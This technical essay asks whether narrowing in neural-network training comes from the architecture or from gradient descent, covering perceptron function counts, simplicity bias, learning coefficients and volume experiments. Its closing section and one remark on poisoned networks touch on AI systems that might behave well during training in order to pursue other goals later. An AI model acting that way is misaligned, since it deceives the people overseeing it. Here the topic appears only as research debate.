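Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. A perceptron computes the constant-zero function only if all seven weights are negative. Random weights meet this condition with probability 1/128, which corresponds to 7 bits. Counting all functions equally gives 128 bits.

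To count only the functions that a seven-input perceptron without a bias can compute, Mingard and colleagues extrapolated from sampled probabilities and estimated about 400 million. The same method gave 91% of the known number for a perceptron with a bias. The constant function therefore has at least five different costs in bits, depending on the measure:

| How functions get their size | Bits for the constant-zero function |
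|---|---|
| All 2¹²⁸ functions counted equally | 128 |
| Functions of a perceptron without a bias counted equally | About 28.5 |
| Random perceptron without a bias | 7 |
| Random perceptron with an extremely small random bias | 8 |
| Random perceptron with a very large random bias | Close to 1 |
| Random perceptron without a bias, inputs coded as −1 and 1 | Infinite |

In the last row, reversing every input reverses the sign of the sum, so the perceptron outputs 1 for exactly half the combinations and can never be constant. Mingard and colleagues consider this an exception caused by the symmetry of that setup. Adding ReLU layers removes it, and with many layers the two constant functions together have nearly all the probability.

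Random weights favour unbalanced functions in general. A quarter of random perceptrons without a bias output 1 for fewer than 32 of the 128 input combinations. Among all functions, only about one in 500 million does.

The theorem fixes the probability of each t but not how that probability is divided among the functions with that t. If the weights are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the function that copies one of five inputs and ignores the rest has a probability of 1/3,840, or 11.9 bits, which is about three times the average for the 370 functions with the same t. If the weights are normally distributed, its probability is about ten times the average, or roughly 10.2 bits.

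### Random networks and simple functions

Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions on seven yes-or-no inputs. They sampled up to ten billion weight settings, recorded the function each one computed, and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect on the results.

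The probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which the function at rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, each is about 1/(88.7r). The most common function would then take about 6.5 bits and the rarest about 134.5, whereas each would take 128 if all functions were counted equally. The 2⁶⁴ most common functions, about one in every 18 billion billion, would account for half of the total probability.

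Most of this range is extrapolation. Ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities far below one in ten billion, and the average function has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The experiment shows that some functions are far more likely than average, but not that Zipf's law holds for the rest.

The common functions were also simple. To measure simplicity, Valle-Pérez and colleagues listed a function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low if the string contains many repeated patterns. Their results fit a general bound from information theory:

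P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the function, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. In the original theory, K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Lempel–Ziv complexity serves as a substitute.

As Mingard and colleagues explain in their perceptron paper, the bound implies that if a map is strongly biased, the bias is towards simplicity, but not that random networks must favour simple functions. The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Nobody has proved it for the computable substitutes, and it captures few differences between architectures.

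A wider spread of initial weights can weaken a network's preference for simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew 100 million weight settings at each of several spreads for ten-layer tanh networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and 40 units per hidden layer. With a spread of σ = 1, the results resembled those for ReLU networks. With σ = 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, which puts each at about 45 bits.

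The much larger number of complex functions can offset a preference for simple ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability also halves with each extra bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found this for σ = 1. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely as a group than simple ones. For example, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions at one level are together about 1,000 times as likely as those at a level 100 bits lower, even though each one is about 1.2 × 10^27 times less likely.

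Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, networks that started with σ = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ = 1. Both did poorly on very complex targets. Functions picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ that fit the training set did no better than chance, as expected from counting them.

They also tried discarding every function above a complexity limit. Counting the remaining functions equally is another possible measure, under which specifying any one of them takes about as many bits as the limit. With 100 training examples, learners usually couldn't fit the data if the limit was below the target's complexity. As the limit rose above it, error grew steadily for a learner that picked functions at random but barely changed for networks with σ = 1. Raising the limit makes any given target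 a smaller fraction of the functions counted, but it has little effect on the target's probability under random weights that already make the added functions unlikely.

The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had 250 random convolutional networks label 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then estimated the probability of each labeling with a Gaussian process. Labelings with fewer estimated decision boundaries near the images tended to be more likely. Mingard and colleagues found that a wider spread of initial weights made random networks produce more complex labelings of 1,000 MNIST images, and that trained networks then generalized less well. But the image networks were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods needed to repeat the full analysis.

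## As the required loss falls, does the target shrink at the same rate in each space?

The previous sections mostly measured the target's size at a fixed tolerance, and the results depended on details such as the spread of the initial weights. The rate at which the target shrinks as the tolerance tightens is much less sensitive to such details. Most ways of drawing the weights give the same rate, but a measure placed directly on functions can give a different one.

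### A law for small tolerances

Let ε be the amount by which a network's loss may exceed the minimum. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the volume V(ε) of the weight settings that meet this limit. When ε is small,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The theorem covers bounded regions of weight space and analytic losses, meaning that a power series describes the loss near every point. (ReLU networks can violate the second condition, because ReLU has a kink at zero.) Dividing by the total volume and taking logarithms gives

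bits ≈ λ · log₂(1/ε) − (m−1) · log₂(ln(1/ε)) + constant

The first term eventually outgrows the others, so each halving of ε adds about λ bits.

If the loss is a bowl that curves upwards in all d directions, the low-loss region's width in each direction is proportional to √ε. The region's volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A direction in which the loss rises like w⁴ adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, because the loss stays low over a wider interval.

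The multiplicity m has a weaker effect. In the network f(x) = awx, with p = aw, the targets around p = 0 and p = 1 both have λ = 1/2, but m is 2 at p = 0 and 1 elsewhere. With standard normal weights and a tolerance of 0.01 in p, the target around 1 took 3.8 bits more than the target around 0. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 widened the gap only to 4.3 bits.

### What a change of measure can alter

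*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and proves that λ and m stay the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the target, such a change multiplies volume by a factor between two positive constants. This can shift the number of bits by only a limited amount, however small ε becomes, and it cannot change the exponent.

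The same argument applies if we replace volume with any smooth probability density that is positive at the target. For example, doubling the spread of the initial weights changes c but not λ.

λ can change when the change of coordinates is not smooth or the density is zero or infinite at the target. For example, the model f(x) = wx can also be written as f(x) = u²x. Both versions have λ = 1/2 for a slope of 1/4, but for a slope of zero, the first has λ = 1/2 and the second has λ = 1/4. The inverse map u = √w is not smooth at zero, and drawing u uniformly gives w an infinite density there. A density that falls to zero at the target raises λ instead, and *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) notes that this can push λ above half the number of weights, which is otherwise the maximum.

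### A network whose functions are rank-one matrices

Suppose a network has 10 inputs, one hidden unit with no activation function, and 5 outputs:

f(x) = a(w · x)

Here w is a list of 10 weights and a is a list of 5. The function is a 5-by-10 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢwⱼ. Every row is a multiple of w, so the matrix has rank one unless it is zero. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error is the squared distance between the network's matrix and the target matrix. To reach a loss of ε or less, the network's matrix must therefore be within √ε of the target.

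For the zero function, the loss is |a|²|w|², where |a| and |w| are the lengths of the two lists. The loss is small if the 5 numbers in a are close to zero or if the 10 numbers in w are, and the first is much more likely. Suppose we draw a and w uniformly from balls of radius 1. If |w| = r is larger than √ε, then |a| must be at most √ε/r, which has probability (√ε/r)⁵. Averaging over r, including values below √ε, gives

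probability = 2ε^2.5 − ε^5

So λ is 2.5. At ε = 2⁻²⁰, where the network's matrix must be within about 0.001 of zero, the leading term is 2.5 × 20 = 50 bits and the exact total is 49. With standard normal weights, λ is still 2.5, but the total is about 60.9 bits.

We can instead measure the matrices themselves. The rank-one matrices form a 14-dimensional surface, because one of the 15 weight dimensions only rescales the weights without changing the matrix. Multiplying every rank-one matrix by the same non-zero number gives the same set, so the part within √ε of zero has an intrinsic volume (the 14-dimensional equivalent of surface area) proportional to (√ε)¹⁴ = ε⁷. The space of all 5-by-10 matrices has 50 dimensions, one for each entry, so the volume within √ε of zero is proportional to (√ε)⁵⁰ = ε²⁵.

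For a non-zero target, we can choose smooth coordinates for the weights near any setting that computes it, so that 14 coordinates determine the function and the last has no effect. Low loss then requires those 14 coordinates to be within roughly √ε of their target values, which gives λ = 7 in weight space too.

The table gives λ and the leading term at ε = 2⁻²⁰:

| Measure | Zero function | Non-zero rank-one function |
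|---|---|---|
| Any smooth positive density on the weights | 2.5 (50 bits) | 7 (140 bits) |
| Intrinsic volume on the rank-one matrices | 7 (140 bits) | 7 (140 bits) |
| Volume on all 5-by-10 matrices | 25 (500 bits) | 25 (500 bits) |

The gap between 50 and 140 bits comes from the new measure, not from moving to function space. If we carry the distribution of the weights over to the matrices, λ at the zero matrix is still 2.5. The density of this pushforward measure relative to intrinsic volume rises about 512-fold each time the distance to the zero matrix halves. It becomes infinite at zero, where the invariance result no longer applies.

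In the quotient space, λ for the zero function depends on which setting we choose to represent each orbit. If we use ordinary volume on the representatives, λ is 2.5 when we choose settings with |w| = 1, 5 with |a| = 1, and 3.5 with balanced settings, where |a| = |w|. For a non-zero matrix, λ is 7 with all three choices.

### Simpler functions have lower exponents

With a second hidden unit, the network can compute every matrix of rank two or less. Statisticians call fitting such a network reduced-rank regression. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) explains that its learning coefficients are among the few with a known general formula. In weight space, λ is 5 for the zero matrix, 9 for a matrix of rank one and 13 for a matrix of rank two. Using intrinsic volume on the set of matrices the network can compute, it is 13 for all three.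 The two measures disagree for functions that a smaller network could also compute, because these functions leave some of the weights free to vary.

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves a related result for networks with polynomial activations and functions that need every unit in the network. At each weight setting that computes such a function, some small changes to the weights may leave the function unchanged to first order. If symmetries account for all of these changes, λ is half the dimension of the quotient space. If an interior setting has others, λ is lower.

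λ can differ between functions even when the set of functions has a simple shape. In Graziani's example f(x) = ba²x², the possible functions form a straight line, but λ is 1/4 for the zero function and 1/2 for the others. Conversely, two branches of the set of functions can cross without lowering λ, because λ depends on how the function varies near each weight setting separately.

A low exponent means that a function is simple for a particular architecture, not simple in general. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

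f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Here f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16 because w⁸ stays close to zero over a wide range of w. Lau and colleagues consider the model contrived and suggest that real networks may behave differently.

### Estimates for trained networks

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network. One is a small model that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) compares a solution that arranges five features as a pentagon with one that arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 instead of 0.069) and a higher local learning coefficient (8.5 instead of 7), because it fixes three more weights and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient.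 For other networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds, because an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known values.

For larger networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by random sampling. Starting from a trained network, their algorithm makes small, noisy changes to the weights. It favours settings with low loss and adds a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

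λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss of the trained network)

Here n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the pull is negligible, each curved direction contributes 1/2, which is the correct value.

The method was accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, whose true coefficients are known from theory. Lau and colleagues also applied it to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower estimates and higher accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. But nobody knows the true coefficients for these networks, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparisons.

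Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check in language models. They rounded every weight in Pythia models, taken at several points in training and with up to 6.9 billion weights, to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They then found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Networks with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit).

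This supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints of one model, but both quantities also tend to rise as training proceeds, so some of the correlation could come from training time alone. It does not confirm the absolute values. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that each weight should need about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits

where d is the number of weights. Their estimates of λ are only in the hundreds. For a model with λ = 500 and 30 million weights, the formula gives less than 0.00002 bits per weight at their tolerance. Choosing between even two values takes 1 bit. The formula assumes that rounding is safe if a grid cell has no more volume than the low-loss region, but a cube-shaped cell can have a small volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

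They also tried other forms of compression, with less regular results. When they approximated weight matrices by products of smaller ones, models with higher coefficients were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare.

### Hundreds or millions?

Scherlis and Belrose found a much larger exponent when they varied the tolerance around Pythia 31M. Their estimated volume was roughly proportional to ε^(N/2), where N is the number of weights and ε is the permitted KL divergence. That exponent is about 15.2 million, so each halving of the tolerance shrinks the volume by about 15.2 million bits, whereas the estimates by Urdshals and colleagues imply a few hundred bits. The exponent was also N/2 for ConvNeXt at tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats.

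Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations. One is that they used KL divergence instead of training loss, and more directions leave training loss unchanged. This could account for part of the gap, but the two measures are closely related. If the trained network reproduces the data distribution exactly, any other network's excess loss on that distribution equals its KL divergence from the trained network.

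Their other explanation is that the normal distribution of initial weights limits how much flat directions contribute. They propose a test of this but have not run it. The explanation seems unlikely to account for an exponent of N/2, because a fixed normal distribution gives a completely flat direction the same probability at every tolerance, so such a direction contributes to the constant but doesn't change the exponent.

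The true exponent for the Pythia measurement must be lower than N/2. The measurement's 20 passages leave at least 10.1 million weights unused, and unused weights add nothing to the exponent, so it can be at most about 10.2 million.

The sampling method probably explains much of the result. Suppose a model has two weights, the loss is w₁², and w₂ has no effect but must lie between −1 and 1. The region with loss below ε is a strip whose area is proportional to √ε. Almost every random direction from the centre leaves the strip through one of its long sides, at a distance proportional to √ε. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the sampled distances fall by a factor of 10, and the estimated area, which depends on their squares, falls by a factor of 100. The true area falls by only a factor of 10. The estimate shrinks as fast as it would if both weights affected the loss, because the sample misses the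 rare directions that run along the strip.

The same thing should happen in a network with N weights. A random direction nearly always changes some weights that matter, so the distance to the boundary is roughly proportional to √ε and the estimated volume to ε^(N/2). This would happen even if most directions were flat.

The low estimates have problems too. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates may be systematically biased, and that some conditions of the theory behind the sampling algorithm do not hold for all neural networks. The estimates also change with β, and the theoretically recommended value was too small for stable sampling.

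The pull towards the starting point may also lower the estimates. If the loss is an ideal bowl with curvature h in some direction, the settings Urdshals and colleagues used for Pythia give that direction a contribution of

½ × 30h / (30h + 300)

A direction with a curvature of 0.1 should add 1/2 to λ, but this formula adds about 0.005. An estimate in the hundreds may therefore mainly count the most sharply curved directions. Neither method establishes the true exponent for Pythia.

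### How small is small enough?

The volume law holds as ε approaches zero, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate at the tolerances people use. In the network with one linear hidden unit, λ is 2.5 for the zero matrix and 7 for every matrix of rank one, however close to zero. Suppose the target is a rank-one matrix 0.01 from zero. At ε = 0.001, the network's matrix can be about 0.03 from the target, so the zero matrix is also within the tolerance, and halving ε adds roughly 2.5 bits. Each halving adds about 7 bits only when ε is well below 0.0001.

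Very small tolerances cause numerical problems. When Scherlis and Belrose reduced the tolerance for ConvNeXt to 10⁻⁶ nats, one estimate collapsed because the computer's arithmetic was too imprecise to locate the boundary.

At ordinary tolerances, the constant can matter more than the exponent. Scherlis and Belrose estimated 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. Since log₂(1/0.01) is about 6.6, even an exponent of N/2 would contribute about 101 million bits, less than a tenth of the total. The rest depends on how sharply the loss curves and where the trained weights lie in the initialization distribution, so a network with a higher exponent can occupy a larger region at that tolerance.

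## How much of the narrowing is due to gradient descent and how much to the architecture?

A target can take far fewer bits under random weights than it takes when we count all functions equally. The difference is narrowing that the architecture has done before training starts. Let u be the target's share of all functions, counted equally, and let P be the probability that random weights compute a function in the target. Then

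log₂(1/u) = log₂(1/P) + log₂(P/u)

The left side is the number of bits we get by counting functions. On the right, log₂(1/P) is the number of bits under random weights, which some kind of search still has to supply. The other term, log₂(P/u), is the number of bits by which the parameter-function map already favours the target.

When a perceptron without a bias learns the constant-zero function on seven yes-or-no inputs, gradient descent accounts for 7 of the 128 bits of narrowing and the architecture for the other 121. About 99.5 of those 121 bits come from excluding the functions that the perceptron can't compute, and the other 21.5 come from the uneven spread of random weights over the remaining functions.

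Attributing the 121 bits to the architecture is a slight simplification, because they also depend on the initial weights. Adding an extremely small random bias changes the split to 8 + 120, and a very large one changes it to roughly 1 + 127.

The architecture's share can also be negative. In the earlier example of two similar images, giving them opposite labels took 2 bits by counting but 3.8 under random weights, so the architecture's share was 2 − 3.8 = −1.8 bits. The estimates by Valle-Pérez and colleagues for 10,000 images can be split the same way. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the 10,000 bits by counting consist of 2,050 under random weights and 7,950 from the architecture. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the figure under random weights is 10,500 bits, so the architecture's share is −500, although this is within the error of the estimate.

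Searches other than gradient descent can also supply the bits under random weights. Guess & Check does so by drawing random weights until they fit the training data, and it adds no bias of its own among the networks that fit. Suppose 5% of random networks that fit the data also generalize well, compared with 80% of trained ones. Gradient descent then has its own bias toward networks that generalize, worth log₂(80/5) = 4 bits. Most of the experiments below test for such a bias by comparing random networks with trained ones.

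### Drawing weights until they fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues drew the weights of small image classifiers uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. At similar values of a normalized loss, these networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

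Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the starting weights used for the SGD half of the comparison. Using LeNet, an early convolutional design, they produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by random sampling, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the randomly sampled ones 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, the SGD networks reached 96.3%.

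The scale of the weights affects SGD but not Guess & Check. Larger weights make the outputs of these ReLU networks larger without changing how they classify images. But when the outputs are large, the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as the labels are right. SGD then almost stops changing the weights while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images. In effect, Chiang and colleagues compared random networks from Guess & Check with SGD networks whose training had ended early.

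Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess & Check had found. These networks already classified all the training images correctly, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. They ended up about as accurate as networks trained from ordinary starting weights.

If the target is zero training error, this extra training achieves zero bits, because the network is in the target from the start. It would achieve some under a stricter target. Peleg and Hein normalized each network's outputs by dividing them by an estimate of how steeply they can change with the input. The loss calculated from the normalized outputs is low when the decision boundary stays far from the training images, and SGD lowered it much further than random sampling did. This doesn't fully explain why SGD networks were more accurate, because after a single pass through the data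 they had about the same range of normalized losses as random ones but were still more accurate at any given loss.

Peleg and Hein found that widening a network left the number of bits needed to fit the labels with random weights almost unchanged. Widening also made little difference to the accuracy of the random networks but made SGD-trained networks more accurate, so the benefit of width in these experiments came from SGD. Adding layers made random networks less likely to fit the labels and less accurate when they did, while SGD-trained networks either got worse or stayed the same. Extra depth therefore reduced the architecture's share of the bits and increased the share that search has to supply.

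The patterns were similar for a fully connected network and a small ResNet, and for photographs of birds and ships from CIFAR-10. But no training set had more than 32 images. At 1 bit per label, finding each network that fits 32 images takes about 4.3 billion draws, and each further image doubles that number.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) kept random sampling and changed other parts of the setup. With a different loss function, they could still reproduce the good generalization that Chiang and colleagues had found, but they couldn't with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. Since both cases used random sampling, this is good evidence that the architecture matters, but it doesn't show how much gradient descent adds.

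In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues looked at individual functions instead of average accuracies. They compared how often SGD found each function with that function's probability among random networks that fit the same data, and the two were closely correlated. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation used to estimate the probability among random networks requires infinitely wide networks. The approximation is therefore inexact for real networks, though not necessarily poor, as the earlier test on ten MNIST images showed.

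A close correlation is also compatible with the gap that Peleg and Hein found. The functions' probabilities vary so widely that a factor of 16 is hard to see, but it is enough to raise the share of networks that generalize well from 5% to 80%, as in the example above.

### Estimating volumes with larger training sets

Researchers can avoid the computation that guessing requires by estimating how much of weight space has a given training loss and a given accuracy on new data. An early example, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), used the Wang–Landau algorithm on a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among networks that fitted the training points, the most common kind had very high accuracy on new points, and this accuracy rose with depth.

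Yang and colleagues extended the approach to several tasks and to networks with up to about a million weights. Typical networks with low training loss usually did at least as well as networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. It was stronger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein, whose random networks did much worse than trained ones. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference. They estimated volumes for classifiers with two-valued weights, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. The table gives their results for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings with no training errors. The last column is the error rate of random networks divided by that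 of trained ones, calculated from their figures.

| Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Difference (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

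Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. The difference in accuracy does shrink, both here and in their two larger networks, although in one of those it rose again between 300 and 600 MNIST images. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two methods that both improve will usually get closer in accuracy. In all three networks, the ratio of error rates was higher with 600 images than with 30 on MNIST, but lower on Fashion-MNIST.

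Gradient descent's advantage in bits may not shrink when its advantage in accuracy does. To express the advantage in bits, we would compare the volume at the most common accuracy with the volume at the accuracy gradient descent reached. Pakman and colleagues found that the volume falls off more steeply around its peak as the training set grows. On MNIST, the difference between the two accuracies fell by a factor of about 2.2 between 30 and 600 training images. If the logarithm of the volume falls with the square of the distance from the peak, a fivefold increase in curvature would offset the smaller difference and leave the number of bits unchanged. Pakman and colleagues' volume estimates cover a range of accuracies only 10 points wide, which in most cases is too narrow to include the accuracy of the trained networks.

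In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent was still ahead with 600 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, so their results don't cover the conditions under which Yang and colleagues found random networks ahead. The trend might continue with more data. The studies also differ in the target. Pakman and colleagues, like Peleg and Hein, required zero training errors, while Yang and colleagues required a low loss and kept the weights within a fixed range. With its weights limited in this way, a network cannot lower its loss just by scaling them up. It probably has to move its decision boundary away from the training examples, as SGD did in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The stricter target might therefore explain why random networks matched trained ones in Yang and colleagues' study but not in Pakman and colleagues'.

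Pakman and colleagues also used an unusual training method. Gradient descent needs weights that can change by small amounts, so their method stores continuous weights but computes with two-valued versions of them. It is unclear how well the comparison generalizes to ordinary networks.

Trained networks can also differ from typical ones in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock). Some were trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and others were found by sampling that favours the states with the most volume. Both kinds generalized well. After memorizing new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank,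 meaning roughly that they used more independent directions.

### Very wide and very deep networks

Mathematicians can compare the two methods exactly for simple networks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that multiply several weight matrices to produce one matrix. The training data consists of measurements of a target matrix, and the network generalizes if it also gets the unmeasured part right. In the experiments, the target was a 5-by-5 matrix of rank one, and the network was given 15 measurements of it. A 5-by-5 matrix has 25 entries, so the measurements leave 10 dimensions undetermined. But the rank-one matrices form a surface with only 9 dimensions, so 15 measurements are enough for a learner that prefers low rank.

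As the layers get wider, the entries of the random product approach independent normal variables. In the limit, its measured part is independent of its unmeasured part, so fitting the 15 measurements gives no information about the other 10 dimensions, and Guess & Check generalizes no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed weights, any advantage over chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width.

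Gradient descent can still recover the target in very wide networks. An earlier theorem proves this for products of two matrices without an activation function, at any width, if the starting weights are small enough and the measurements reliably distinguish low-rank matrices. The preference for low rank comes from gradient descent in this case, because very wide networks with random weights don't have that preference.

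Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, so if the target also has rank one, a deep random network that fits the measurements tends to be close to the target. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Their result applies when the weights are rescaled so that the product has length 1 and the target also has length 1.

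Peleg and Hein found that depth made random image classifiers worse, but the results are compatible. Depth strengthens the architecture's bias toward certain functions, which helps only if the target is one of them. Nearly all random networks with many ReLU layers compute constant functions, which can't separate zeros from sevens.

The width theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. It also fixes the permitted training loss in advance, so it doesn't rule out that random networks of a given width would generalize if that loss were set low enough.

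For ReLU networks, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random networks generalize if a smaller network can explain the data and there are enough examples. They assume that all weights lie within fixed bounds and consider a random choice among the settings that fit. Their proof builds on earlier work on networks whose weights have a limited number of possible values. In outline:

1. Suppose a small network with w units per layer computes the right function, and the large network has W units in each of D layers.
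2. In each layer of the large network, let w units copy the small network. Any extra layers just pass the results along.
3. Each copying unit has about W incoming weights, so about wW weights per layer have to be close to particular values. Many of these values are zero, so that the copying units ignore all the others.
4. The units that nothing listens to can have any weights within the bounds.

So about wWD of the roughly W²D weights matter. For a small network with 4 units per layer and a large one with 10 layers of 100 units, that is about 4,000 out of more than 90,000. The target is then much more probable than if every weight mattered, and random networks need fewer examples to generalize. The theorem bounds the error after n examples by about wWD/n, times a factor that depends on how precise the weights have to be.

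That factor can be large. Suppose the small network has 3 layers, the weights and the 10 inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of the true value. The general bound then makes the factor about 56. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees nothing below about 225,000 examples, more than twice the number of weights in the large network. The guarantee covers networks with more weights than examples only when the layers are more than about 250 units wide. Madhow and Wang show that small networks that tolerate errors in their weights have better guarantees.

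They also let an adversary corrupt some of the training labels. Random networks that fit all the labels, including the corrupted ones, can still agree with the correct function on most new inputs. In a version where depth grows with the amount of data, the error is at most about the network's width times the corrupted share, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 100 units wide, the guarantee is useful only if well under 1% of the labels are wrong.

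### What the volume hypothesis claims

People use "volume hypothesis" for several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Most of the volume of weights that fit the data generalizes well | Random networks that fit the data but do little better than chance |
| Random networks that fit the data generalize as well as trained ones | A gap that remains with well-tuned training and plenty of data |
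| Training finds each function as often as random sampling does among networks that fit | Functions that training finds much more or much less often |
| Training tends to end in regions with a large volume | Regions that training reaches at rates unrelated to their volume |

The claim that most of the volume generalizes well has considerable support if "well" means better than chance. The random networks of Peleg and Hein were 82.8% accurate where chance is 50%, and those of Pakman and colleagues reached 75% where chance is 10%. Very wide matrix products are a proven exception.

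This claim can't hold for every task, whatever the architecture. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set. If we keep the training labels of a two-class problem and reverse all the test labels, the same weight settings still fit the training data and occupy the same volume, but a network that was 80% accurate on the test set is now 20% accurate. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, which doesn't depend on the test labels.

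Studies disagree more about whether random networks do as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein found that trained networks did much better with up to 32 images, and Pakman and colleagues found a smaller advantage with 600. Yang and colleagues usually found either no gap or one that favoured random networks.

The correlation found by Mingard and colleagues suggests that the claim is approximately true for individual functions, but it could hide a preference of a few bits. *The Grokked Illusion* doesn't directly contradict the claim, because two weight settings can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. But its results suggest that trained networks aren't typical of weight settings with the same accuracy.

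The last claim in the table concerns the region in which training ends. Scherlis and Belrose split the probability of ending in a region into two factors:

probability of ending in a region = volume of the region × average density of trained networks in it

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, measured in bits. Volume is a good guide to where training ends up if it varies much more between regions than density does. In one experiment, the regions around normal networks were about 33,000 bits larger than those around poisoned ones, so density would have to favour the poisoned networks by about as much to cancel the difference. If two regions differed in volume by only 4 bits, a modest difference in density could easily reverse which one training is more likely to reach.

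### Does counting predict what training finds?

What to count became a public dispute after Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to a report by Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that might behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. One argument in the report is that training is likely to produce such systems because there are more of them. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should memorize their training data and fail on everything else.

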